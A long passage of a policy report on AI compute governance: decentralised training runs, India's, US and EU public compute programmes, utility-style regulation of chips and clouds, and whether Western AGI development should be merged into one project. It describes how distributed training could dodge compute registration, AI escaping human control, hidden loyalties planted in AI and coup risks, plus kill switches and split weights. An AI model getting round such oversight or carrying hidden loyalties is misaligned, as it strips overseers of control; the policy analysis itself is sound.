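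Pluralis, by contrast, wants to make it impossible to extract the full model, so that the network can charge for its use and share the income. Each contributor holds only one stage. Contributors would own part of the model, but they could not take a copy and run it elsewhere, as they could with an open-weight model. Pluralis runs the service that admits new computers. It also runs the one that saves copies of the model during training, so it would seem to have all seven stages, even if no contributor does.

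By contrast, Marin, an open research project, relies on one source of chips but develops its models in public. The foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife Lori donated the compute for its largest model, which has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for any one token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says outsiders can follow the run live, and the project publishes its code, experiments and training logs. Training on 18 trillion tokens would use about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Researchers can examine and challenge every decision, but the project may need another donation of compute to train its next model of this size.

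### Rules that depend on finding large data centres

Governments can regulate compute partly because large data centres are easy to find. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* warns that developers could avoid registration and monitoring by spreading out their hardware. They could also rent from several cloud companies and keep each part of a run below the reporting threshold. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. A cloud company might notice the traffic between the parts, but the sites training INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only about every 38 minutes, and a developer trying to hide could vary the timing.

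Lowering the threshold would help only up to a point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI until it is safe, has proposed an international agreement that would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be registered. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes the proposal. Even the smallest participants in the Covenant-72B run would have had to register, because their eight B200s have about as much computing power as 18 H100s. Most contributors to Pluralis-8B would not have had to, because a single consumer chip is far below the limit.

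*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. That looks pessimistic as a forecast about community projects, which are far behind the frontier and have few chips to draw on because hyperscalers control most of them. A secret frontier run would still need hundreds of thousands of chips, and governments could look for the purchases even if there were no single large building to find.

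Small networks could still train dangerously capable models later. At the MIT model's rate of progress in algorithms and data, a training run the size of Covenant-72B's could match Grok 4 in just under seven years, even if the network never grew. It would take less time if AI research sped up and the new methods spread. Such a run might have little effect on who leads in AI, but it could give dangerous capabilities to people whom data-centre rules wouldn't cover.

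Stopping a decentralised run could be harder than finding it. In a true peer-to-peer network, the computers coordinate among themselves, so there is no operator whom a government could order to shut it down. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised, and the two large runs of 2026 still had centralised parts. Pluralis could have stopped admitting computers to its run, and Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage provided by one company, Cloudflare.

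## Public computing programmes and utility regulation

Volunteer networks are much too small to replace the hyperscalers. Governments that want compute to work like a utility can instead pay for chips and share them out, or leave the chips privately owned and regulate how the owners treat their customers.

### India's shared chips

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion at the time) over five years. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay SpaceX about the same amount for a single month. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) cites an analysis that puts compute subsidies at over 40% of the mission's budget.

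Companies supply most of the chips, which the government does not buy. Fourteen companies, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, have won bids to supply them, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The lowest bid for each type of chip sets its price, and the government pays part of the user's bill. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) puts the subsidy at up to 40%. The government pays the whole bill for the companies chosen to build India's own foundation models (large general models that others can adapt), according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*.

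Startups with experience in AI, small companies, government bodies and researchers with a minimum citation record can apply. Requests for fewer than 5,000 chip-hours get automatic approval once a month, and a committee reviews larger ones. Five thousand chip-hours would run eight H100s for 26 days, or the cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for 18 minutes.

Officials quote a price of about 65 rupees an hour, well under a dollar (IANS, 2026). *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (Ministry of Electronics & IT, 2025) lists higher prices for better chips, with lowest bids of 153 rupees for an H100 and 323 for a B200. Business Standard gives an average of about 115 rupees across the first three bidding rounds. The 40% subsidy would reduce that to 69 rupees, so the official figure is probably an average after the subsidy. An H100 would cost a subsidised user about 92 rupees,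 or roughly a dollar.

By March 2026 the programme had signed up 38,231 chips. Business Standard's account of the first round, ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost* and Yotta's winning bid to supply 8,192 B200s give the types of about two-thirds of them. The identified chips add up to about 36,000 H100-equivalents. The rest range from small chips equivalent to 0.1 H100s to AMD chips equivalent to 1.3, so the total is probably between 37,000 and 52,000. That is 0.2% to 0.3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and less than Huawei has at Horinger.

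Many of these chips are idle or not yet installed. In February 2026 the Takshashila Institution counted 15,114 chips in use and just over 300 users. Veda.ng, citing an Economic Times report of a letter to suppliers, gives a lower count of 7,418 chips in use, with 12,638 assigned by the programme and 33,099 committed by suppliers. A senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake" in India.

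Chips are idle in India even though frontier labs cannot get enough of them. The Takshashila Institution suspects that paperwork is to blame. One person interviewed for *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) said that a seven-day limit on leases made it risky to fine-tune a model (to train an existing model further for a particular purpose). Another pointed to past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, a state-backed AI supercomputer, and said that many of the programme's chips were better suited to running models than to training frontier ones. Demand is also limited because most Indian startups adapt existing models, which takes far fewer chips than training a new one.

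The government is now trying to keep the suppliers profitable. Business Standard reports that the government will probably encourage them to rent chips to customers worldwide at commercial rates. In the latest bidding round, for 10,000 more chips, it will also buy five years of chip time from the winners and pass it on to users as they apply. At the earlier average bid, buying every hour on those chips would cost about 50 billion rupees, almost half the mission's budget. Taxpayers would bear most of the risk that nobody wants the chips, which will be old by the end of the contract.

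Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, published in October 2026, predicts that India's data centres as a whole will mainly serve foreign cloud companies, because domestic demand lags far behind capacity. It also predicts that Chinese developers will be keen to rent spare Indian capacity as long as US export controls allow it. The US rule on remote access that took effect in November gives them less scope to do so.

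### What India has got for its money

The government had approved 237 projects and chosen 20 proposals for foundation models by August 2026, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The results so far include two language models from the startup Sarvam AI, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, a speech model from Gnani.AI and a video generator from Avataar AI.

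ANI's figure of 9.3 million approved chip-hours looks incomplete. Sarvam alone received 4,096 H100s, which would use that many hours in 95 days. Even that grant was about 0.3% of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

Sarvam has since begun offering a service that runs other developers' open-weight models, some of them Chinese. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, accept that a company with public support should answer for this, but they put more of the blame on a policy that picks champions without building an industry around them. The service is a reasonable commercial choice for Sarvam, since open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. Indian customers may benefit too, although India then depends on foreign developers for the next model.

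Singh's interviewees disagree about whether to spread the chips more widely. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India wants to concentrate them among a few deserving users, because scale matters so much for frontier models. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs the research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, would give researchers working on Indian languages and safety a basic allowance with little paperwork, and give startups more as they show results. The programme's chips combined could not support a frontier lab, so Subbarao's approach seems the better use of them.

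Sahdev opposes any public spending on chips. He argues that compute gets cheaper without public help, while data in India's many languages will not be collected unless somebody pays for it. This is a strong argument about the cost of a given level of ability, which has fallen very quickly. But renting chips became more expensive in early 2026, and when capability rises fast, a subsidy that brings access forward by two years could be worth a great deal, though it is worth very little if the chips then go unused.

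### The American and European programmes

The United States launched a pilot of its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. It gives American researchers and teachers free access to government supercomputers and to services that companies donate. At launch, its computing capacity was equivalent to a few thousand H100s. The task force that designed the full version asked for $2.6 billion over six years, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every three and a half weeks in the third quarter of 2026.

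Critics worried about who would receive the money. In 2023 the AI Now Institute wrote that the original proposal would have amounted to one or a few contracts with the largest cloud companies. It added that access to compute would not by itself change the market that had produced such concentration. Publicly funded credits on a hyperscaler's cloud give researchers more access, but they also add to the hyperscaler's revenue.

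The European Union's AI factories are supercomputing centres that also advise their users. The EU and the host countries jointly fund them, and startups, small companies and researchers can apply for computing time, much of it free. The EU had chosen 19 sites by October 2025. The largest machine among them, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100, although scientists outside AI also use it.

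In 2025 the EU also announced plans for up to five "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. Much of the money would come from private investors. If each chip had the computing power of 2.5 H100s, five sites would together have the equivalent of about 1.25 million H100s, slightly more than Anthropic used in December 2025.

| Programme | Who pays | Who can apply | Price to the user | H100-equivalents | Share of world compute at the end of 2025 |
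|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI, signed up by March 2026 | Private owners buy the chips; government and users pay rent | Startups, small companies, researchers, public bodies | Usually 60% of the lowest bid or more | 37,000–52,000 | 0.2–0.3% |
| IndiaAI, in use in February 2026 | As above | As above | As above | About 15,000, if the average chip was worth one H100 | Under 0.1% |
| NAIRR pilot at launch | US agencies and corporate donors | US researchers and teachers | Free | A few thousand | About 0.02% |
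| JUPITER | EU and Germany | Researchers and companies | Free for much research and for many small companies | About 24,000 | 0.1% |
| Five EU gigafactories, as planned in 2025 | Private investors, EU and member states | Companies and researchers | Not set in 2025 | About 1.25 million | 6% |

The gigafactories are the only programme in the table on the scale of a frontier lab, but they would have to open quickly to matter as much as one. If the world's compute kept tripling every year, their 1.25 million H100-equivalents would be 2% of the total at the end of 2026 and 0.7% at the end of 2027. A public programme could keep its share only by growing as fast as the industry. One way would be to require every large new data centre to reserve a few per cent of its capacity for public use.

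### Whether public compute spreads control

India's programme mainly spreads access. Private companies own the chips, and officials decide who can use them. The Indian government has also ordered its own machine for a state data centre in Delhi, with a capacity of about 1.1 exaflops (a billion billion operations a second). That is equivalent to about 550 H100s if the figure refers to 8-bit operations, or 1,100 if it refers to 16-bit operations. European governments control a larger machine, JUPITER, through the public bodies that own it, but its users still have to apply for time.

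The Takshashila Institution proposes replacing India's portal with vouchers that users could spend at any cloud company that met common technical standards. In return, users would have to publish the models and data they produced, which India's current scheme does not require. Vouchers would give people access to chips much faster, but much of the public money would go to Amazon and Microsoft. The duty to publish would do more to spread control, because anyone could then run the resulting models without asking the government or the developer.

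Bruce Schneier proposes publicly funded models, which would go further than free computing time. The agency in charge would make the design decisions, including whether to use copyrighted works and who gets access when demand exceeds capacity. Schneier on Security argues that such models would set a baseline of price, quality and ethics for private companies to match. Voters would have indirect control over at least one supplier. The public model would put competitive pressure on the others only if customers could use it for their work, which is more likely for routine tasks than for the longest and hardest ones.

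### Utility duties at each layer

Most countries leave electricity, railways and telephones at least partly in private hands and impose legal duties on the owners. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman apply this kind of regulation to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They prefer rules made in advance to antitrust cases, which take years, deal with one company at a time and depend on courts that have narrowed the law. Companies may also hesitate to sue a supplier they depend on.

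The main tools are these:

- A duty to serve obliges a supplier to accept every customer who meets its published terms.
- Equal treatment obliges it to offer everyone the same price and conditions, including its own businesses.
- Price rules make it publish its prices, or let a regulator set them to cover costs and a reasonable return.
- Separation bars it from owning businesses that compete with its customers. An American law of 1906 stopped railways from carrying the goods of companies in which they had a stake.
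- A public option is a publicly provided service that competes with the private ones.

| | Chips | Data centres and cloud services | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to serve and equal treatment | Designers and factories serve customers equally while chips are scarce | Cloud companies take all comers on the same terms | Developers that sell access offer the same terms to every application maker |
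| Price rules | No secret discounts for favoured buyers | Published, uniform prices, possibly set by a regulator | Published prices for access |
| Separation | Not yet, because designing chips and data centres together may have real benefits | Cloud companies may not own AI labs or applications | Could stop a model developer from competing with the applications built on its model |
| Public option | Subsidies for new factories, preferably for smaller firms | A publicly run cloud | Public datasets and publicly trained models |

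Most of the entries follow Narechania and Sitaraman. The ban on discounts for chips and the separation of models from applications extend their reasoning, and the publicly trained models are Schneier's idea. Narechania and Sitaraman also propose making it easier to switch suppliers, for example by having every cloud company and model developer accept the same commands. Some businesses have said that even a 20% discount would not persuade them to switch cloud companies.

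### A cloud company that supplies its own rival

Google supplies chips to its competitor Anthropic, but it also owns part of Anthropic, so it has some reason to treat the company well. A cloud company with no stake in a rival that rents its computers could harm that rival just by raising its prices.

Suppose, for illustration, that the cloud company spends $2 to supply a chip for an hour. Its own lab and the rival each need one chip-hour and $1 of other costs to produce a batch of answers that sells for $4.

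| Rent per chip-hour | Rival's profit per batch | Own lab's profit on paper, at the same rent | Profit of cloud company and its lab together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.20 | $0.80 | $0.80 | $1.00 |
| $3.50 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 | $1.00 |

At $3.50 the rival loses money on every batch and eventually has to leave the market. The cloud company's lab makes the same loss on paper, but its parent collects the rent, so the group still makes $1. Lawyers call this a price squeeze. Narechania and Sitaraman describe how the US Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint against AT&T, whose competitors had to buy access to its lines at high wholesale prices while it sold its own internet service cheaply. The Court held that AT&T had no duty to deal with them in the wholesale market, and therefore no duty to offer them fair terms there.

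A duty to serve would stop the cloud company from turning the rival away, but not from charging $3.50. A rule requiring equal treatment would not prevent the squeeze, since both labs already pay the same rent. It would help with other kinds of favouritism, such as giving the company's own lab the newest chips six months early. A regulator enforcing it would have to check delivery dates, chip types and network speeds as well as prices.

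A price cap of $2.20 would end the squeeze if the regulator knew the true cost. If the cap were below cost, the company would stop building data centres, and if it were too high, the rival would remain exposed to the squeeze.

A cloud company separated from any AI lab would have no reason to drive a lab out of business, because it would lose a customer. It could still sell all its chips to the highest bidder, so Narechania and Sitaraman would combine separation with equal treatment of customers.

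A public cloud would help the rival only if the cloud had enough chips. India's whole programme could replace at most about 4% of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. A smaller developer that needed a few hundred chips could move to a public cloud, and that option would limit what private companies could charge it.

### Whether rules can keep up

Critics say that AI changes too fast for utility regulation, and they are right about setting prices for models. The 500-fold fall in the price of GPT-3.5's level of ability equals about fourteenfold a year, so a price that matched costs in January would be fourteen times too high by the following January. Prices for chip-hours change more slowly, but a rise of around 30% in a few months would still leave regulated prices out of date if they were reviewed only once a year.

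Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the structure of the industry changes much less than the technology. A few companies have controlled chips and cloud services throughout the recent advances, and a ban on owning a competing business needs no revision when a new model comes out. They also warn against waiting, because an industry that has grown rich can block rules it once would have had to accept.

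Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) object in *The Digital Gorilla* to treating AI as infrastructure at all. They argue that electricity strengthened the people and companies who used it, whereas some AI systems now exercise power directly, for example by deciding who gets a loan. This is a good reason not to rely on utility law to protect loan applicants. It is a weaker objection to regulating chip rental, because chips are much closer to a standard product.

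Regulators can also be captured, coming to serve the companies they oversee. The companies know their own costs and can hire the regulator's best staff. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that agencies at least have to consult the public, and that simple rules are easier to police. Anyone can see whether a cloud company owns an AI lab, whereas judging whether $2.20 is a fair price takes an expert with access to the company's accounts. Simple rules also leave less room for political favours. A regulator with wide discretion over who gets chips would give a president another way to reward and punish AI companies, in addition to the power to restrict models.

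Utility regulation can entrench the companies it is meant to restrain. Many electricity companies received exclusive territories and a reasonably secure return on what they built. Madabushi points out in Latitude Media that AI still has room for smaller competitors, which such a regime could shut out. A company that earns a return on its capital also has a reason to invest more, so the regime could encourage the hyperscalers to build even more.

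However, separation and duties to serve do not require exclusive territories, and both make it easier for new companies to enter. The risk of entrenchment comes mostly from guaranteed profits and from subsidies to already dominant companies. India's promise to buy five years of chip time similarly guarantees its suppliers an income, though they are small by world standards.

### Equal access and dangerous capabilities

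A duty to serve everyone conflicts with keeping dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. Project Glasswing depended on Anthropic choosing a few partners for its first Mythos model, and a strict equal-access rule would have forbidden that.

Utilities already refuse some customers for safety reasons. An electricity company can decline to connect a house with dangerous wiring, as long as it applies the same standard to every house. An AI developer could likewise limit a model to customers who passed published security checks, and a competitor that passed them would get access too. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that lawmakers worried about bad actors could license users at the cloud or model layer, or make suppliers liable for misuse so that they screen their customers.

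Deciding which refusals are really about safety is difficult, because a developer can also have commercial reasons for limiting what customers get, as with Anthropic's reversed policy on degraded answers. An outside body would have to review refusals, and during a rapid rise in capability it would have to finish within days. Otherwise a developer could keep a competitor away from its best model for several months, even if it eventually lost the dispute.

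If equal treatment also covered the lab's own staff, a lab could not use a new model for research long before its customers could. That would share a speed-up in research with customers more directly than any other rule here, but it would also push labs to release models before they had finished testing them. A safer version would limit the lab's use of an unreleased model for capabilities research, but leave it free to test the model.

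### Which tools would act in time

| Tool | What it spreads | Speed during a rapid rise |
|---|---|---|
| Public compute | Access; some control if the public owns the machines | India took a year from approval to opening its portal, and a fixed number of chips soon becomes a small share |
| Duty to serve and equal treatment | Access | Fast if the rules already exist and someone can settle disputes within days |
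| Price rules | Access | Too slow for models, possible for chip-hours with frequent reviews |
| Separation | Control, among companies | Slow to carry out, but needs little updating afterwards |
| Public models | Access, and control through elected governments | Slow, unless the government adapts an existing open-weight model |

Separation would divide control at the frontier the most, because no company could own both the chips and a leading lab. It would also take the longest. The US government sued to break up AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1974, and the break-up took effect in 1984. A new law could be quicker than a court case, but Google would still have to separate chips, data centres and models that it designed to work together.

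Narechania and Sitaraman also discuss cooperatives, which would give control to users. Universities, charities and the government could jointly own a research cloud and decide how to run it. Early American legislatures did something similar when they restricted voting rights in turnpike, canal and bank companies so that customers who owned shares had more say. A cooperative's members would have to raise the money for its chips, so it would probably remain far smaller than a hyperscaler.

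None of these rules would stop the richest lab from renting most of the world's chips at a fair price. A separated cloud company that treated every customer equally could still sell 80% of its capacity to one lab willing to pay for it. To prevent that, a regulator would have to limit each customer's share during a shortage, which would mean deciding how much compute one lab may have.

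## One Western AI project or several

A government could merge the leading labs into one project instead of limiting each lab's compute. Supporters hope this would end the race between companies and make the most dangerous models easier to guard. Opponents fear that one organisation would hold the power that several companies now share.

The debate is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. A government could create a single AGI project by combining the existing labs or by shutting down all but the leading one.

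### A partnership led by the United States

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading AI companies. The allies could include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and members of the European Union. The companies could include Nvidia, ASML and TSMC as well as the labs. China would stay outside because the risk of theft would be too high.

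People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a closer comparison. Its member countries contributed different amounts and received different degrees of access to the technology. He also notes that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

The project would grow in five phases:

1. The members agree on funding, sites and private partners. They commit to buying the next generation of AI chips, because other customers will already have ordered the current one.
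2. The project builds a data centre and trains a frontier model, with risk assessments and tests before, during and after training.
3. If this pilot goes well, the members pay for newer chips and a larger model. They face the same decision again every one to two years.
4. Private and national projects join. Chip makers sell their best chips to the project first, and perhaps only to the project, for a fixed period.
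5. The project makes agreements with rival states, which could check that it is not training a model in secret.

In the fourth phase, the project's priority for chips would have the effect of a ban. Companies could still train smaller models, and could buy the project's old chips once it moved to newer ones. But the world's compute was roughly tripling every year in 2024 and 2025, so about two-thirds of it at any time was less than a year old. A project that bought a whole year's output could therefore own most of the world's compute, even if everyone else kept all their existing chips.

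The project could offer the finished model through its own service, or send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, which would adapt the model and sell access. Belfield compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations, with inspectors making sure that nobody diverts any. Licensing could spread access widely, but the project would still choose who got a licence.

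The US government would make most of the important decisions. The data centres would be in the United States, and American agencies would guard them. Congress and the courts would oversee the project. Allies and companies would have no formal vote, but they could object or leave.

The threat to leave would lose force as the project grew. A company that left during the pilot could still buy the newest chips, but one that left in the fourth phase might have to wait until the project had finished with them. The Netherlands and Taiwan would keep more influence, because the project would depend on ASML's machines and TSMC's factories.

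Belfield ranks this partnership against private projects and a purely national one on seven properties. He puts it first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding races, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. He ranks it second on security, behind the national project, and last on feasibility. He accepts that it would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

His argument from cost looks weaker than it did in 2024. He expected the largest data centres to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030, a sum few companies could risk alone. But private companies have since paid for most of an industry that spends close to $1 trillion a year, and several of them are still at the frontier.

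### Racing between companies and with China

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025) examines the arguments for and against merging Western projects into one, including the effects on racing, the security of model weights and the concentration of power. Forethought also published the report on AI-enabled coups.

A merger would end the competition that tempts Western companies to neglect safety. Forethought thinks the benefit would be smaller than it first appears, because teams inside a single project could still race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, because it gives companies reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research and build safer products for customers who can tell the difference. In 2026, for example, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's competitors,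 found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

It is less clear how a merger would affect the race between the United States and China. A country with a long lead can afford to slow down at a dangerous moment, so speeding up now could allow more caution later. Pooling the labs' chips would help to build that lead. But Forethought gives several reasons why the plan might fail:

- China might merge its own labs in response.
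- A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative.
- China might try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan.
- A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause.

Belfield is more hopeful about China's reaction to an allied project. A US president could not easily plan a surprise attack in secret if several other governments and companies had to take part. The project would also have to tell its members about each large training run, and could share some of that information with China.

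Compute estimates from the end of 2025 suggest that China would have had trouble keeping up. The five leading American labs were together using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. Chinese companies owned roughly 1 million, not counting smuggled chips or those they rented abroad. Even if all Chinese AI projects had merged, they would have had about a sixth as much compute as the five American labs combined.

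One way Forethought says it could be wrong is that, if China lacks the chips to respond, a merger would lengthen the American lead and reduce the pressure to race. But the advantage would be limited. Much of the labs' compute was serving customers, and OpenAI's compute was quadrupling every year, so OpenAI would have matched the merged project's compute in about 11 months without a merger.

### Fewer systems to protect, but a better target

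In some ways, a single project's model weights would be easier to protect from theft. The project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them, and help from the government's best experts. When several labs have similar models, a thief can target the lab with the weakest security.

However, a single project would attract more serious attacks, and might do so earlier, before its defences were ready. A very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate labs would have. Forethought also thinks the government could provide strong security for several companies, or require them to have it.

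Belfield argues that companies are unlikely to adopt the strictest security measures by themselves. Staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their own phones, undergo intrusive background checks and ask permission to travel. These measures would slow research and drive some people away, so a company that adopted them alone would fall behind. Requiring every lab to adopt them would remove that disadvantage without a merger.

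On balance, Forethought expects a single project's weights to be harder to steal. The added security would stop many criminals and weaker states, but China has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive to try. Merging the projects would therefore do more to keep dangerous models from small groups than from China.

Protecting the weights would not prevent distillation. A single project could reduce distillation by selling less access, but honest customers would also get less access.

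### Why Forethought prefers several projects

Forethought's main objection to a merger is that it would concentrate power in three ways.

A single project would have no rival lab with the expertise and motive to expose abuse. If its leaders gave their AI a hidden loyalty, fewer independent experts would be able to notice.

Second, the project would face less pressure to sell access. Competing companies try to sell better products sooner and at lower prices. A monopoly could keep its best system for itself, leaving everyone else comparatively weaker.

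Third, the project would become closer to the government. A president has limited time and can supervise one project more closely than several. The government would give the project state resources and gain influence over it. All three changes would make a coup easier.

Lawmakers could try to prevent these problems by requiring the project to publish what its AI can do and to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. They could also bar the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But Forethought has not seen a plan that looks strong enough, and asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring such limits.

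Forethought expects competition to be more durable than promised checks, because a company that stops selling good products loses customers to its rivals even if nobody enforces a rule. Promised checks depend on the people they restrain continuing to support them. In June 2026, for example, the US government resorted to export controls ten days after the White House set up a voluntary testing scheme.

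Forethought concludes that merging the labs would probably be bad overall, but calls this a very uncertain best guess. It says that how well a government designed and ran either arrangement would matter more than the number of projects. For example, a single project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. Or several companies could each need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

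### Objections to this verdict

Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, and acknowledges that many people think it is higher. It has not modelled how this risk trades off against the risk from concentrated power. People who worry more about losing control of AI have more reason to want fewer projects, because each project is another chance for something to go wrong.

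Suppose that each of four projects has a 5% chance of building an AI that escapes control. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁴ ≈ 18.5%

A single project with a 5% risk would be much safer than four labs with independent 5% risks. But the labs use similar methods, so their risks are unlikely to be independent. If all four would succeed or fail together, the total risk would be 5% with one project or four. A merged project that used its extra chips to move faster could also be riskier than any of the four.

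Another objection is that several projects may not keep power distributed, because one lab could use AI to speed up its research and leave the others behind. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI becomes powerful enough to be in effect a world government. By default, a private company's AI would answer to its chief executive or its board and shareholders. If this scenario is likely, a time-limited project run by several democracies looks better than a private one, though Forethought stresses that this is one consideration among many.

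The 2024 analysis suggests ways to stop one lab from getting that far ahead. The leader could be required to accept outside oversight, sell cheap access to models close to its best, and sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. At the growth rates in the MIT model, the leader's effective compute rises 11.4-fold a year, so competitors would get models about 11 months old. Selling these weights would have made little difference to released models in 2026, because open-weight models were only about four months behind. It would matter more if a lab's unreleased models were far ahead.

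A single project might also be able to pause when competing companies could not. Anthropic, for example, was speeding up its own research in 2026 even as its chief executive called for an industry-wide slowdown. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) argues that being able to stop for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable while AI is improving very quickly.

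A single project would pause only if its leaders wanted to, and they might continue out of fear of China. A government with the legal authority could also order several companies to pause together. The export controls of June 2026 restricted who could use models but did not stop anyone from training them, so ordering a pause would probably require a new law.

### How the answer depends on the assumptions

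The numbers in this table are only illustrative. The table compares the chance that AI escapes human control with the chance that a small group seizes power, assuming that the two outcomes are equally bad and mutually exclusive. In each cell, the first figure is for several projects and the second is for one.

| Assumption | AI escapes control | A small group seizes power | Total | Better option |
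|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, close to Forethought's view | 8% → 7% | 4% → 8% | 12% → 15% | Several |
| AI is five times as likely to escape control | 40% → 35% | 4% → 8% | 44% → 43% | One, narrowly |
| Power is just as concentrated with several projects | 8% → 7% | 8% → 8% | 16% → 15% | One, narrowly |
| A single project pauses when it needs to | 8% → 2% | 4% → 8% | 12% → 10% | One |
| Checks on a single project mostly work | 8% → 7% | 4% → 5% | 12% → 12% | Neither |
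| A merger makes the race with China worse | 8% → 10% | 4% → 8% | 12% → 18% | Several, clearly |

Four of the five changes are enough to remove the advantage of having several projects, which supports Forethought's view that nobody should be confident about the answer. Starting with a single project is also harder to reverse than starting with several, because a government can merge companies later, but a single project with a large lead might resist being broken up.

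### A design that would share control

In 2024, Forethought leaned against merging Western AI development into one project, but in a January 2026 proposal it tentatively favours an international project. The later work is less developed, and *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of it as part of a line of research that Forethought does not plan to continue.

The 2026 proposal is modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that countries founded to build and own a global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat shows several countries can jointly build a technology with commercial and strategic value.

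The nine founders of the AGI project would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and the project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work.

The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or whether to release a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would hold 15% of the votes between them, so they and the United States would have 67% together. Any four of the eight could block a major decision by refusing to agree.

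The design also includes physical protection against an American takeover. Only half the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them.

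This would give the allies much more control than Belfield's partnership, in which they could only object or leave. But a determined American government might be able to get around the protections. Its engineers could try to disable the switches in the data centres on American soil, or copy the weights while a model was running. The arrangement would also do little for people in countries outside the coalition, who would depend on nine governments to set the terms of their access.

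### Several companies and one government in 2026

In June 2026, one government restricted access to the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI, which weakens the assumption that several companies mean several independent centres of power. Even so, a single project would probably have left customers worse off. Because there were several companies, customers could still use older American models, and OpenAI could object in public. A single Western project partly owned by the government could have withheld a new model without anyone outside knowing it existed.

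Nobody has merged the Western labs, but several proposals for more public control appeared in the autumn of 2026. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the US government to take over the AI companies, which he compares to oligarchs holding a weapon of mass destruction. When readers took this as a call for a bailout, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he meant expropriation. Belfield thinks that would meet strong legal and political opposition, while buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars.

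Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. One difference that matters a great deal for nationalisation is that the Manhattan Project did not have to take over a large private industry already building bombs.

European governments are creating a new project instead of merging existing ones. On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission. It will combine public computing capacity with private investment in one research laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be non-profit, with €800 million of private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier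 research lab* reports total initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

Anthropic spent about a billion euros on compute and infrastructure every ten days in the third quarter of 2026. The laboratory could do useful research and train people, but it would need far more money to compete at the frontier. If it succeeded, it would add another Western project under different governments rather than merge existing ones.

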